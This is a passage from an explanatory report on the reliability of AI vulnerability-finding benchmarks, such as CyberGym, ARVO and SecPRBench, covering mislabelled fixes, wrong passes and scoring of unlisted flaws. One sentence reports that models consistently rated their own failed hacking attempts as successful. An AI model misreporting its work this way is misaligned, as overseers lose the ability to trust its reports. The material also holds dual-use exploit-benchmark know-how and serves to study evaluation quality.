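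For language models, waiting also raises the risk that the test items were in the training data. Paramitha and colleagues left large language models out of their experiments for this reason. They suggest training a model on data up to one year and testing it on flaws published the next year, but many flaws in the "safe" code are still unknown at that point. Recent test items are also scarce. The CVE-only data used by Loose and colleagues had only 18 fixes newer than GLM-4.7's training data.

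Testers could avoid this conflict by saving a model's answers now and scoring them again in two years. The model would not have seen the later discoveries, and the labels would be more complete. The new score would come too late to help anyone choose a current model, but it would show how far off the original score was.

### Training that tolerates wrong labels

Other methods try to make training less sensitive to wrong labels. Croft and colleagues trusted only the "vulnerable" labels in the Firefox data and treated all other files as unlabelled. Their most successful method used CodeBERT to turn each file into a list of numbers. It averaged these lists separately for the vulnerable and unlabelled files, then treated the files closer to the unlabelled average as reliably safe. A classifier trained on the vulnerable and reliably safe files labelled the remaining ones, and the final detector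 learned from all these labels.

This raised recall on reported flaws from 53% to 66% and AUC from 0.70 to 0.77, still well below the 0.89 achieved with the hidden flaws added. The method was much less useful for repairing the dataset. Its first stage produced a list of suspect files that included 56% of the known hidden flaws, but only 3% of the listed files had one, so a reviewer would have to read more than 30 files to find each flaw.

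Croft and colleagues also tried a correction that assumes reported flaws are a random sample of all flaws. It divides every score by the average score of known vulnerable files that were kept out of training. Their data casts doubt on this assumption, since hidden flaws were relatively more common in some parts of Firefox, such as the media code. Dividing every score by the same number also cannot change the ranking, so the small rise in AUC they report, from 0.70 to 0.73, must have another cause, perhaps the separate tuning of the model.

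Filters can also remove too much. Le and colleagues tried three ways of removing wrongly traced functions from their training data. Only about 6% of the functions were wrongly traced, but the filters discarded 31% to 49% of all functions. The best filter raised F1 only from 0.35 to 0.36 on Big-Vul and from 0.61 to 0.62 on Devign.

Better training also does not change the test labels. If it helps a detector find more vulnerabilities that are labeled safe, the measured false positive rate can rise even when the detector makes no additional mistakes.

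## Do benchmarks that run the program avoid the problem?

Benchmarks that run the program avoid part of the problem. A crash shows that a flaw exists whether or not anyone has reported it, and the first commit where the crash no longer occurs is probably the fix, even if its message doesn't mention the flaw. But the builders of these benchmarks still use commit messages to describe the tasks and to decide which ones to keep. The scoring can also be wrong, because the versions before and after a fix may differ in other ways too.

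### From a crash to a commit

When OSS-Fuzz finds an input that crashes a program, it saves the input and reports the crash to the developers. For most projects, it then builds the latest code about once a day and runs the saved input again. When the program no longer crashes, OSS-Fuzz marks the flaw as fixed.

This gives a range of commits that should contain the fix. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the image software ImageMagick. OSS-Fuzz confirmed a repair at a commit that only edited the project's change log. The real fix was somewhere among 14 commits, which together changed 83 files.

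ARVO finds the fix by bisection. It builds the program as it stood at the middle commit and runs the saved input. If the program still crashes, the fix came later; otherwise, the fix is that commit or an earlier one. ARVO then repeats the test on the remaining half, so it can narrow 14 commits to one in about four steps.

The hard part is building old software. ImageMagick relies on 15 separate components, and an old version often won't compile with new versions of them. ARVO therefore fetches the version of each component from the time of the commit. In a test on 100 random OSS-Fuzz flaws, it reproduced 81, while OSS-Fuzz's own tool reproduced 37. That tool failed on all 24 flaws in programs with five or more components, so a dataset that relied on it would be biased towards simple programs.

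If OSS-Fuzz had found the overflow in `read_title`, bisection would have led to the commit "fix length handling" as easily as to one with the message "fix buffer overflow in read_title". The lack of a CVE wouldn't have mattered either. ARVO contains 6,138 flaws from 311 projects, and Mei and colleagues link only 221 of them to a CVE. A dataset built from CVE records would probably miss most of the others.

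But OSS-Fuzz has to find the flaw before the developers repair it. If the developer of the image library had noticed the missing length check first, OSS-Fuzz would have no crash on record, and the fix would still be silent. The method also misses flaws that don't cause a crash. It misses many that depend on exact timing too, because the saved input doesn't trigger those reliably.

### How often is it the right commit?

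Mei and colleagues checked ARVO's results against the OSS-Fuzz records in the OSV database, which also link flaws to fixes. The two sources had 2,219 flaws in common. The researchers sorted these by whether the sources named the same fix, then examined 100 from each group by hand.

| Do the sources name the same fix? | Share of flaws | ARVO correct | OSV correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yes | 66.6% | 97% | 97% |
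| Partly | 12.5% | 93% | 93% |
| No | 20.9% | 63% | 32% |
| Weighted average | | 89.4% | 82.9% |

ARVO's accuracy over its whole collection may be lower than 89.4%. The programs in the comparison had an average of 0.83 dependencies, against 4.05 across ARVO, and bisection is harder when a program has many dependencies. The figure also can't be compared directly with the audits of function-level datasets, because it measures whether ARVO found the right commit. If that commit also contains unrelated changes, labelling every function it changed as vulnerable would still produce errors.

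Most of ARVO's wrong answers are commits that stopped the crash without repairing the flaw. For example, a developer may have changed the compiler settings or the harness, the small program that passes inputs to the code under test. If the harness for the image library began rejecting large files, the saved picture might no longer reach `read_title`, and the crash would stop even though the overflow was still there.

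OSS-Fuzz's own records contain more errors. Mei and colleagues found that 1,518 of 10,440 records (14.5%) were wrong. Some described crashes that nobody could trigger reliably, and others placed the fix in the wrong range of commits. In more than 300 cases, the saved input still crashed the newest version of the program, although OSS-Fuzz had marked the flaw as fixed.

One record from automated testing listed a commit that only edited a README file as the fix for a buffer overflow. The developers fixed the overflow almost two years later. ARVO found the error by running the saved input that triggered the overflow on later versions. A dataset built from the original record would have labelled the vulnerable code between those two commits as safe, so datasets based on automated testing can also contain hidden vulnerabilities.

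### Where commit messages come back

*CyberGym* takes 1,368 of its 1,507 tasks from ARVO and the other 139 directly from OSS-Fuzz. For each task, it compiles the code from before and after the fix and confirms that the original input crashes only the earlier version. An agent's input must also crash only the earlier version to pass the differential check.

In CyberGym's main setting, the agent also receives a short description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. The builders had GPT-4.1 write these descriptions by rewording the message of the commit that stopped the crash. They told it to keep the names of functions and files, leave out the repair, and add no new ideas, so a vague commit message would produce a vague description.

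To prevent this, the builders first had GPT-4.1 remove tasks with poor commit messages. A message passed if it described the flaw or the fix in at least one full sentence or gave the flaw's location. It failed if the commit fixed more than one issue.

These rules don't require a message to mention security. "RawDecoder::decodeUncompressed(): sanitize bpp" passed because it names the function, although few readers would recognise it as a security fix. "Fix illegal memory access" failed because it doesn't give the error's location, although it strongly suggests a security flaw. Adding the function name to "fix length handling", as in "read_title: fix length handling", would probably change it from a fail to a pass.

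The filter removes some fixes because their messages don't seem to describe security fixes. In one case, running the program had identified the fix, but the filter rejected it because of its message, which said that the program shouldn't try to send an alert to a disconnected peer. The builders gave GPT-4.1 this message as an example of what to reject, explaining that it looked more like a change in functionality.

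The builders checked 150 tasks that the filter had kept and 150 that it had removed. Six of the kept tasks lacked enough information to locate the flaw, and ten of the removed ones should have stayed. GPT-4.1 therefore applied the filter's rules fairly well, but a clear, detailed message about the wrong flaw could still pass the filter.

Shi and colleagues apply a similar filter in CyberGym-E2E, even though their agents look for flaws without a description. That stage halved the candidates to about 1,400, the largest cut in the process. Later steps removed candidates that wouldn't build, lacked suitable tests or failed an expert's review, which left 615 tasks in the first version.

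### Does the filter make the test easier?

CyberGym leaves out tasks with vague commit messages, which probably makes its main setting easier. Agents would have had to find those flaws with very little guidance, in codebases that typically contain nearly 400,000 lines. GPT-4.1 solved about 9% of the tasks with a description and 3.5% without one. But GPT-4.1 was released in 2025, and these figures compare a good description with none, so a current model might lose much less from a vague one.

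Dropping such tasks can still be reasonable. An agent told only to reproduce an "illegal memory access" might find a real one other than the reference bug, and the benchmark could count that as a failure. Dropping commits that fix several issues also makes it clearer which flaw the agent should trigger.

It is much harder to tell whether the discarded flaws are difficult to trigger. A developer may describe a fix in three words because the error was trivial, or because nobody fully understood it. Irsan and colleagues found that reported and unreported fixes differ in the types of flaw they address, but those differences could make the unreported flaws either easier or harder for an agent.

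CyberGym provides weak evidence that its filter doesn't favour flaws with short inputs. Agents do worse when the original crashing input is long, and solved only about 10% of tasks where it exceeded 100 bytes. The 300 tasks in the builders' check, half of which the filter had removed, had inputs about as long as those in the full dataset. But the builders chose a stratified sample, which may account for some of the similarity.

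For CyberGym-E2E, we don't even know whether the filter raises or lowers scores, because it changes which flaws are in the benchmark but gives the agent no extra help. Published scores can't show this, since they cover only the tasks that remained. Researchers could test it better by restoring the discarded tasks, writing new descriptions for them from the crash reports and code changes, and comparing the success rates.

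### An audit of all 1,507 tasks

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked whether the parts of each CyberGym task fit together. They used the flaw behind the task's supplied crash report as the reference bug, then checked whether the description and the selected code change concerned that flaw and whether the "fixed" version removed it.

A language model, deepseek-flash, assessed every task twice. Its answers agreed on 1,400 tasks. Two experts independently reviewed each of the other 107, and a third decided when they disagreed. Because the model can make the same mistake twice, reviewers also checked 90 of the 1,400 tasks without seeing its answers, and changed two labels.

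After these corrections, 338 tasks (22.4%) had inconsistent materials. In 205 of them, the fixed version still contained a flaw that matched the description. Ding and Wu judged the fix incomplete in 178 of these. In the other 27, the description was broad enough to cover a separate flaw.

In another 110 tasks, the description and the code change both concerned a flaw other than the reference bug. Some of these errors arose because the bug was linked to the wrong commit. For example, ARVO's record for a crash in the emulator QEMU describes a memory error in a virtual network card but links it to a commit that changed how QEMU loads programs. When CyberGym's builders take both the code change and the message from such a commit, the description is wrong too, even if the developer wrote a clear message.

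The remaining inconsistencies were smaller. In 14 tasks only the description was misleading, and in nine only the code change was wrong. One misleading description names a text-search function in the network software nDPI, but the flaw is in another function with a similar name.

The true number of inconsistent tasks could be higher or lower than 338. The audit relied mainly on reading code, so many of its labels weren't checked by running a test. Both labels the reviewers changed were false alarms, and that error rate would imply about 12 wrong labels among the 1,400 agreed tasks. The reviewers checked 40 tasks labelled consistent and found no missed problems, but a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to 7.5%.

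### Passing with the wrong flaw

Ding and Wu also examined the inputs from a complete run of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The agent had one attempt of up to four hours at each task, without web search. It could test inputs on the vulnerable version but not on the fixed one. Its final inputs passed the differential check on 1,286 tasks, or 85.3%.

The researchers then checked whether each of these inputs triggered the reference bug. They accepted 782 automatically because the type of crash and the three functions nearest to it matched the original report. Ten inputs produced no usable sanitizer report, so they counted them as unproven. For nearly all the rest, they used deepseek-flash to trace the cause of the crash in the code, without giving it the task's description or code change. The model classified 89 inputs as triggering a different flaw.

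Requiring inputs to trigger the reference bug lowered the pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%. If all ten unproven inputs had triggered it, the rate would be 79.4%.

| Result of the audit | Tasks | Passed the differential check | Also judged to trigger the reference bug |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No inconsistency found | 1,169 | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| Matching flaw left in the fixed version | 205 | 71.7% | 61.5% |
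| Description and code change concern another flaw | 110 | 63.6% | 34.5% |
| Only the description is misleading | 14 | 64.3% | 42.9% |
| Only the code change is wrong | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| All tasks | 1,507 | 85.3% | 78.8% |

The largest drop is in the 110 tasks whose descriptions concern a different flaw. An agent may follow such a description exactly and still miss the reference bug. Ding and Wu didn't examine the agent's steps to confirm that this happened. They argue that a benchmark should state whether the target is the specific flaw behind the crash report or any flaw that fits the description.

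Correcting the descriptions wouldn't remove every wrong pass. Among tasks where the audit found no inconsistency, 39 of the 1,052 passing inputs still appeared to trigger a different flaw.

One of these was arvo-12312, a task based on the text-rendering library HarfBuzz. The reference bug is a buffer overflow in the code that reads one kind of font table. The agent's input doesn't contain that kind of table. It crashes the vulnerable version because of a missing check in the code that reads another font format.

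The input passed because the developers had also fixed this second flaw between the two versions. The code change selected for the task doesn't touch that part of HarfBuzz. But the differential check compares only whether the two versions crash, so the agent got credit for reproducing the task's flaw, which its input couldn't reach.

Silent fixes can cause the same error. Suppose the image library has a second overflow in `read_author`, and its developer repairs it in a commit called "tidy up" shortly before fixing `read_title`. If the benchmark's vulnerable version comes from before both commits, a picture with an author name that is too long would pass the task for `read_title`. The benchmark's builders would have no advisory or clear commit message to warn them about the other fix.

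Using versions that are closer together reduces this risk. Shi and colleagues take the last version that still has the flaw, usually the one immediately before the fix, and discard a candidate if the gap is more than ten commits. But a single tangled commit can still repair two flaws.

Nobody has independently checked the verdicts behind these results, so Ding and Wu give no error rate for them. They warn that two different flaws can produce matching crash reports, in which case the automatic matching would count them as the same flaw. The language model may also have treated one flaw as two, or two as one. The results come from a single run of one model, so another agent could have a very different share of wrong passes.

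### Failing with the right flaw

An incomplete fix causes the opposite error. The differential check is reliable only if the fixed version no longer contains the reference bug. If the developers blocked only one of two ways to trigger the bug, an agent may trigger it the other way. Its input then crashes both versions, and the benchmark counts the attempt as a failure.

This seems to have happened in a task based on rawspeed, a library for reading camera files. It could read past the end of a row of pixels. The developers added the missing bounds check for red and blue pixels but not for green ones, and a later commit added it for all three. GLM-5.3's input crashed the vulnerable version in the expected place, but it also crashed the fixed version in the same function, so it failed the benchmark's test.

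An agent can still pass a task with an incomplete fix if it happens to use the route the developers closed. GLM-5.3 passed 147 of the 205 tasks whose fixed version still contained a matching flaw.

In total, 149 of its final inputs crashed both versions, and Ding and Wu's procedure classified 20 of them as having triggered the reference bug. Accepting all 20 would raise the stricter pass rate from 78.8% to 80.1%. So in this run, the differential check wrongly accepted more inputs than it wrongly rejected. The 20 are uncertain, since the fixed version may have crashed for a different reason.

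CyberGym's builders already knew that some fixes were incomplete, and had confirmed 18 cases by hand after comparing crash reports from each program before and after its fix. Ding and Wu mark 217 tasks as having a fixed version that still has some or all of the reference bug. The counts differ partly because the builders could find a case only when an agent's input had exposed it, whereas Ding and Wu looked for remaining flaws in the code. Ding and Wu also had to decide when the same mistake in two copies of a function counts as the same flaw, and a stricter definition of the same flaw would lower their count.

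For the 18 cases, the builders replaced the fixed version with the first later one that fully removed the flaw. This prevents wrong failures but can allow more wrong passes, because a later version may also include unrelated fixes. Ding and Wu recommend testing any replacement with inputs for other flaws as well as the original one. Adding only the missing repair to the old fixed version instead would keep the difference between the vulnerable and fixed versions small, but would require more work for each task.

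### From about 20% to above 90%

When CyberGym appeared in 2025, the best results were 17.9% of all tasks for Claude Sonnet 4 and 22.0% of a 300-task subset for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. Later scores include 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83% for Claude Mythos Preview. *TrendAI ranks first on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark* (Gibson, 2026) reports 97% for a system from the security company TrendAI, nearly four points above the previous leader.

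Wrong passes can't explain most of this rise. Even by Ding and Wu's stricter standard, GLM-5.3 solved more than four times as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 did in 2025. Some of the gain comes from giving agents more time. The 2025 tests limited agents to 100 steps and mostly turned off extended reasoning, while GLM-5.3 worked for up to four hours per task at its highest reasoning setting.

The errors matter more when comparing the top systems. A system that scores 97% fails only about 45 tasks, so it must pass more than half of the 110 tasks whose description appears to concern the wrong flaw. The score doesn't show whether it passed them by finding the reference bug anyway or by triggering another flaw that happened to disappear between the two versions.

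The security company depthfirst noticed similar problems in its own research, and its *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* argues that the difference between scores of 90% and 95% may mostly reflect how well a system has been tuned to the benchmark. It recommends tests that also cover finding unknown flaws and repairing them. One newer test, Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), covers finding and patching flaws, and its top score on 5 November 2026 was 80%.

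A four-point lead on CyberGym could reverse if scoring counted only passes that involve the reference bug. Suppose one system passes 97% of tasks, but 7% of its passes involve the wrong flaw, about the share Ding and Wu found for GLM-5.3. Another passes 93%, with only 2% of its passes wrong. Under the stricter scoring, the first system would get 90% and the second 91%.

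## How should a benchmark score a real vulnerability that is not on its list?

An agent that searches a whole codebase without a vulnerability description may report a real flaw that the benchmark's builders didn't know about. The builders can count that report as a success, count it as a failure, or leave it out, and their choice can change which model ranks first.

### One benchmark, two scores

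CyberGym-E2E gives agents no description of the flaw and scores them both on fixing any flaw and on fixing the reference bug. Shi and colleagues apply four checks in order, and an attempt must pass each one to reach the next. The agent's input must crash the program (stage 1), and its patch must stop that crash (stage 2), keep the developers' tests passing (stage 3) and also stop the crash from the original OSS-Fuzz input (stage 4). The first score counts attempts that pass stage 3, and the second counts those that also pass stage 4.

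The table gives the share of the 920 tasks that passed each stage, with a limit of 90 minutes and $10 per task. The last row has no cost limit, because Claude Opus 4.6 costs much more per token than the other models. "Patch only" is a separate, easier test in which the agent receives the original input and the crash report.

| Model | Patch only | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
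| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 44.3% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 39.5% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 65.0% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

GPT-5.4 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 22 percentage points at stage 3, where any flaw counts (about 606 tasks to 403), but by less than 2 at stage 4, where only the reference bug counts (about 204 to 189). A difference of 15 tasks out of 920 could easily be chance.

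The order of the models can reverse between stages 3 and 4. On the first 615 tasks, the three best older models at stage 3 were Gemini 3 Pro (22.6%), GPT-5.2-Codex (20.7%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (19.2%). At stage 4, the order was Claude Opus 4.5 (7.6%), GPT-5.2-Codex (6.5%) and Gemini 3 Pro (5.0%). These gaps are small, but both rankings come from the same attempts.

Agents that crashed the program usually repaired the flaw too, so the main difficulty was finding a flaw. The drop from stage 3 to stage 4 mostly reflects which flaw they found. In about 400 tasks, GPT-5.4 repaired something but didn't stop the original crash. Shi and colleagues explain that a project often has several flaws and that one underlying mistake can cause different crashes, so these tasks don't amount to 400 new flaws.

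Stage 4 can also give the wrong result about what an agent found. A patch that makes the image library reject all malformed files might block the original input by accident, even if the agent never noticed the overflow in `read_title`. Or an agent may find the reference bug but add a check only where its own input crashed, leaving another route to the bug open. Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of patches were shallow in this way and left the underlying defect in place. Such patches still count as successes at stage 3 if they pass the tests.

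All these models now have successors, but as depthfirst pointed out in August 2026, results for newer models mostly cover the older reproduction task. For example, TrendAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.5% and Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8% on that task. Those scores can't show whether newer models still find so many flaws other than the reference bug, because models are given a description of the flaw to trigger.

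### New flaws among the failed attempts

Agents found previously unknown flaws even when the task was to reproduce an old one. In the original *CyberGym* experiments, 759 of their inputs crashed the version that was supposed to be fixed. All 759 failed the differential check, so the benchmark scored them as failures. *CyberGym* then tested these inputs on the latest version of each program, and 35 still caused a crash. Tracing the causes and removing duplicates left nine flaws that nobody had reported, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average.

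The builders also had agents search the latest versions of 431 projects without giving them a description of any flaw. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which led to seven confirmed new flaws, and GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, which led to 22. Four flaws appeared in both sets, so the search found 25 in total.

Published totals for these discoveries differ slightly. The paper's abstract gives 34 new flaws, which matches the detailed results (9 + 25), and 18 incomplete fixes. Its introduction gives 35 new flaws (10 + 25) and 17 incomplete fixes, and the *CyberGym* project page gives the same totals as the introduction.

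The researchers most likely moved one case from the first category to the second, incomplete fixes. Both counts of the reproduction attempts total 27 cases (10 + 17 and 9 + 18). The project page lists 17 incomplete fixes, none of which affected the latest release, while the paper's detailed results list 18, one of which did. A flaw that an incomplete fix left in the latest release could reasonably go in either category.

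When the paper came out, developers had fixed ten of the 34 new flaws, but only four of the 34 had received a CVE. At least six of the fixed flaws therefore had no CVE. A benchmark built only from CVE records would have left them out, although the agents had already shown that they were real.

### The case for each scoring rule

Scoring only the reference bug keeps tasks comparable, because every agent has the same target and none can gain points by finding an easier flaw nearby. Vals AI applies this rule to repairs in CyberBench. The agent's patch must stop the original input from causing an error, and the patched program must behave like the maintainers' fixed version on hidden test inputs.

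A safe repair could fail the second requirement. Suppose the image library's maintainer rejects long titles, while the agent cuts them to 64 bytes. Both changes remove the overflow, but the two programs respond differently to a picture with a long title. Shi and colleagues test behaviour instead of comparing code because they found that many successful patches repaired the same underlying mistake as the developers' patch but in a different place.

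The reference-bug rule works best when the agent knows which flaw to look for. In CyberGym-E2E, the agent doesn't know this and can stop after its first success. If a program has three equally obvious flaws and an agent always repairs one at random, it will pass stage 3 every time but stage 4 only a third of the time. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the benchmark team's institute, therefore suggests telling agents to keep searching after the first flaw. A failure at stage 4 would then be less likely to result from stopping early.

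Giving credit for any demonstrated flaw better measures what an attacker or defender gains. An attacker may need only one flaw, and repairing a real flaw helps users whether or not a database lists it. It also doesn't require the benchmark's builders to know every flaw in a program, which is very hard even when they write the program themselves. Half of the hand-made problems in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a $60 million hacking competition, contained flaws their creators didn't know about, according to ZenML's *Reinforcement Learning Environments for Autonomous Cybersecurity Testing* (2026), which summarises a talk by David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd.

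One drawback is that an agent can keep choosing the easiest flaw. CyberGym-E2E averages six or seven tasks per project, often from different versions of the same code. If an easy flaw survived in several of those versions, an agent could get credit for it several times.

Crashes also vary in importance. Brumley's team tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Anthropic's Mythos triggered 39 of them and Gemini about half. Mythos then escaped V8's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain such attacks, in 30 cases, but Gemini never did. A score based only on crashes would greatly understate the difference between the two models.

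Brumley's team proposes an "audit task" that combines the two rules. The agent must find as many flaws as it can, and an automatic check runs every input it submits. Its score is recall on the known flaws multiplied by the share of submissions that pass the check. Suppose the list has four flaws and an agent submits six inputs, of which three trigger different listed flaws, two trigger new ones, and one does nothing. The score is 3/4 × 5/6, or 0.63. The new flaws don't count as false alarms, though they don't raise recall at first.

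The new flaws are then added to the list, which grows from four to six. The agent's recall rises from 75% to 83%, while the recall of another agent that found the original four and no others falls from 100% to 67%. Testers have to recalculate old scores before comparing them with new ones. The additions also skew the list towards the kinds of flaw that the tested agents are good at finding. The system relies on crash reports to separate new flaws from duplicates, which can produce errors, as it can in CyberGym.

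Another option is to report two totals, one for the flaws on the list and one for real flaws that are not. The US defence research agency DARPA did this in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched open-source programs with planted flaws. The systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. DARPA separately reported that they had found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The first total allows a fair comparison on known flaws, and the second records the additional discoveries. For benchmarks that can test each report by running the program, this seems better than combining the two into one score.

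Having experts judge every unmatched report is the fairest rule. They can confirm logic errors that never cause a crash and reject crashes that don't matter for security. This also takes the most work, so it makes sense to run automatic checks first. CyberGym had to search for new flaws among only the 35 inputs that still crashed the latest versions, instead of all 759.

Language models could reduce the cost further, as long as they don't grade their own work. Brumley's team found that models consistently rated their own hacking attempts as successful, even when the attempts had failed.

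### When no crash can confirm a report

Many benchmarks have no automatic way to test whether a reported flaw is real. Their builders compare each report with a list of known flaws, and often count it as a false positive if nothing matches. This lowers an agent's measured precision, and the effect grows with the number of real flaws missing from the list.

Suppose a program has ten real flaws, but only four are on the list. Agent A reports six of the real flaws, Agent B reports three, and each also makes two false reports.

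| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Listed flaws reported | 3 | 3 |
| Unlisted flaws reported | 3 | 0 |
| False reports | 2 | 2 |
| Measured precision | 3/8 = 37.5% | 3/5 = 60% |
| True precision | 6/8 = 75% | 3/5 = 60% |
| Measured recall | 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |
| True recall | 6/10 = 60% | 3/10 = 30% |

Agent A finds twice as many real flaws with the same number of mistakes, yet its measured precision is much lower. In general:

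measured precision = true precision × share of the agent's real finds that are on the list

For agent A, this is 75% × 50%, or 37.5%. The earlier formula for hidden vulnerabilities doesn't apply here, because these benchmarks have no fixed set of items labelled safe.

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on five web applications with 118 known flaws. In one experiment, agents using Gemini 3.1 Pro and a structured testing method found 48 of the known flaws and made 45 reports that matched nothing on the list. The researchers counted all 45 as false positives, which gave a precision of 51.6%.

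Elsewhere, however, the paper defines a false positive as a report that matches no known flaw and that nobody can validate, for example by exploiting it. Some of the 45 might not meet that definition. If ten were real vulnerabilities, the precision would be 58/93, or 62%. If all were real, it would be 100%. The team confirmed the listed flaws by exploiting them manually, but this doesn't show that the applications had no others.

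The true precision could still be close to 51.6%, since language models make many false reports. But Dahiya and colleagues use the 45 reports as evidence for their own system, in which the language model does not make the final decision. Their company also tests its own models in the study. An independent check of the 45 reports would make the argument for their system much stronger.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) handles unmatched reports more cautiously. Its benchmark, SecPRBench, contains 265 code changes from projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL, nearly all of which introduced a flaw that somebody later reported. An agent with access to the repository reviews each change and lists any security problems. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then judges whether any of the agent's reports correctly explains the cause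 of the known flaw.

Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the known flaws, GPT-6 sol 76.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 74.0%. The differences are not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues don't calculate precision, because they consider unmatched reports "not necessarily false positives". They publish the number of reports per task instead, as a measure of how much a developer would have to read.

Leaving unlisted reports out of the main score avoids penalising real discoveries, but it also means that long lists of doubtful reports don't lower that score. Anthropic's Defending Code software, which guides a model through a security review, raised Claude Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed. It found six flaws that all eight models had missed in ordinary reviews, but each review that found one of these flaws contained more than a dozen reports. Without judging the other reports, nobody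 can tell whether a developer would have found it worthwhile to check them all.

An incomplete list can also lower SecPRBench's second measure, the share of tasks in which the agent's first report describes the known flaw. If an agent puts a different but equally serious flaw first, the task doesn't count toward that share.

Yang and colleagues also gave the agents repaired versions of the changes. The judge never credited an agent with finding the known flaw in a repaired version, but it checked only for that flaw, so the agents could still have made false reports. Grok 4.6 made only 4% fewer reports on average after the repair. Most of its reports on the repaired code must have been false or about something else, and the benchmark doesn't separate the two.

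The judge seems reliable at its narrow task of comparing a report with a known explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 and an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed on 96.9% of 2,143 reviews. The researchers checked 25 of the disagreements by hand and agreed with Opus in 21. But deciding whether an unlisted flaw is real is harder, so these figures don't show that a language model could replace the experts.

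### Fixed later, or still unfixed

An unmatched report may describe a flaw that developers later fixed silently, or one that they haven't fixed at all. Later versions of the code can help confirm the silently fixed flaws. Of the 759 inputs that crashed CyberGym's "fixed" versions, 724 no longer crashed the latest versions. Bisection could find the commits that stopped those crashes, though someone would still have to check that each commit repaired the flaw.

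Later commits can help reviewers judge a report even when it comes without a crashing input. If an agent reviewing an old change to Firefox describes a missing check, and a developer added that check a year later, the report is more likely to be correct. A reviewer could compare SecPRBench's unmatched reports with later commits before asking experts to judge the rest. The developer may have added the check only as a precaution, so its addition wouldn't prove that the old code was vulnerable.

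A project's history can't help confirm a flaw that nobody has fixed, and the lack of a fix is weak evidence that a report is false. The nine new flaws from CyberGym's failed attempts had already gone unfixed for more than two and a half years on average. Confirming such a flaw requires an input that triggers it, an expert's analysis or the maintainers' agreement.

A flaw can also move from one group to the other while a benchmark is running. In DARPA's final, maintainers independently found and repaired one of the 18 unplanted flaws at about the same time as the competing systems. Benchmark builders should therefore keep unmatched reports, with the date and exact code version, so they can recheck them when new fixes appear.

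## Where does the comparison with silent fixes break down?

Even a perfect search for silent fixes would leave a benchmark's list of flaws incomplete, because it would miss flaws still in the code.

### Flaws that nobody has fixed

A silent fix leaves a commit that a careful reader of the project's history can find, but an undiscovered flaw leaves no such trace. If nobody had noticed the missing length check in `read_title`, no search of the image library's commits would show that the function was vulnerable.

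Recent disclosures suggest that there are many flaws that no earlier commit has touched. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied 13 large US organisations with early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. By June 2026, these organisations were disclosing more than four times as many vulnerabilities a month as in 2025. Chinese firms, which had no access to the model, showed no comparable rise. Much of the increase probably came from flaws of this kind.

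A firm can also raise its count by publishing flaws that it would once have fixed quietly. Mosk notes that the figures reflect decisions to publish as well as discoveries, so more disclosure could explain part of the rise. The figures also can't show how many flaws remain.

Benchmark builders can start from discoveries instead of commits. *HoF-Bench* (2026) contains 95 CVEs that the security company AISLE credits to its AI systems, from eight projects including OpenSSL and curl. Before AISLE reported these flaws, a dataset built from known fixes could have listed the affected functions as safe. But the benchmark covers only what one company's tools have found, in projects where they had already found at least five flaws.

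Commit searches eventually find some of these flaws, because developers usually fix a flaw once somebody reports it. Until then, the overlap between two separate searches gives a rough estimate of how many are missing. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting how many marked fish are in the next.

In the open search by *CyberGym*, GPT-4.1 found seven new flaws and GPT-5 found 22, with four in both sets. If the searches were independent and all flaws equally easy to find, the total would be 7 × 22 / 4, or just under 40. The two models found 25 between them, so about 14 would remain. This calculation isn't in the *CyberGym* paper. The true number is probably higher, because language models tend to find the same easy flaws, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. The searches also missed flaws that don't cause a crash.

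### Two versions of the code, or one

Someone looking for silent fixes can compare the code before and after a commit. The line added to `read_title` shows which function to examine and what the mistake probably was. Someone looking for a new flaw has only the unfixed code and must first decide where to look.

*CyberGym* offers a rough comparison because it tested the same agent on the same flaws with different amounts of information. GPT-4.1 did better with a description of the flaw than with the code alone, and much better when it also had a record of the function calls leading to the original crash. The easiest setting added the fix and the repaired code to the description and crash record, so the agent's success there can't be attributed to the repaired code alone.

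In other ways, recognising a fix can be harder than finding a flaw. A fix detector has to judge every commit, usually without running the program. An agent looking for flaws can choose where to search, try an input and see whether the program crashes. GPT-5.4 found and repaired a flaw in about two thirds of the CyberGym-E2E tasks, whereas the best code-only detector missed 80% of known fixes at the 0.5% limit. The models and scoring rules differ too much for these figures to show which task is harder, but the figures are not evidence that a model that does badly on diffs will also do badly on whole programs.

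Searching a large project is only part of the difficulty of finding a flaw. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave models the file that contained a known flaw, so they didn't have to search the whole project. The models still had difficulty finding flaws in OpenBSD, the Linux kernel and FFmpeg, but could find one in FreeBSD in a few attempts. A diff would have narrowed the search further, to particular lines.

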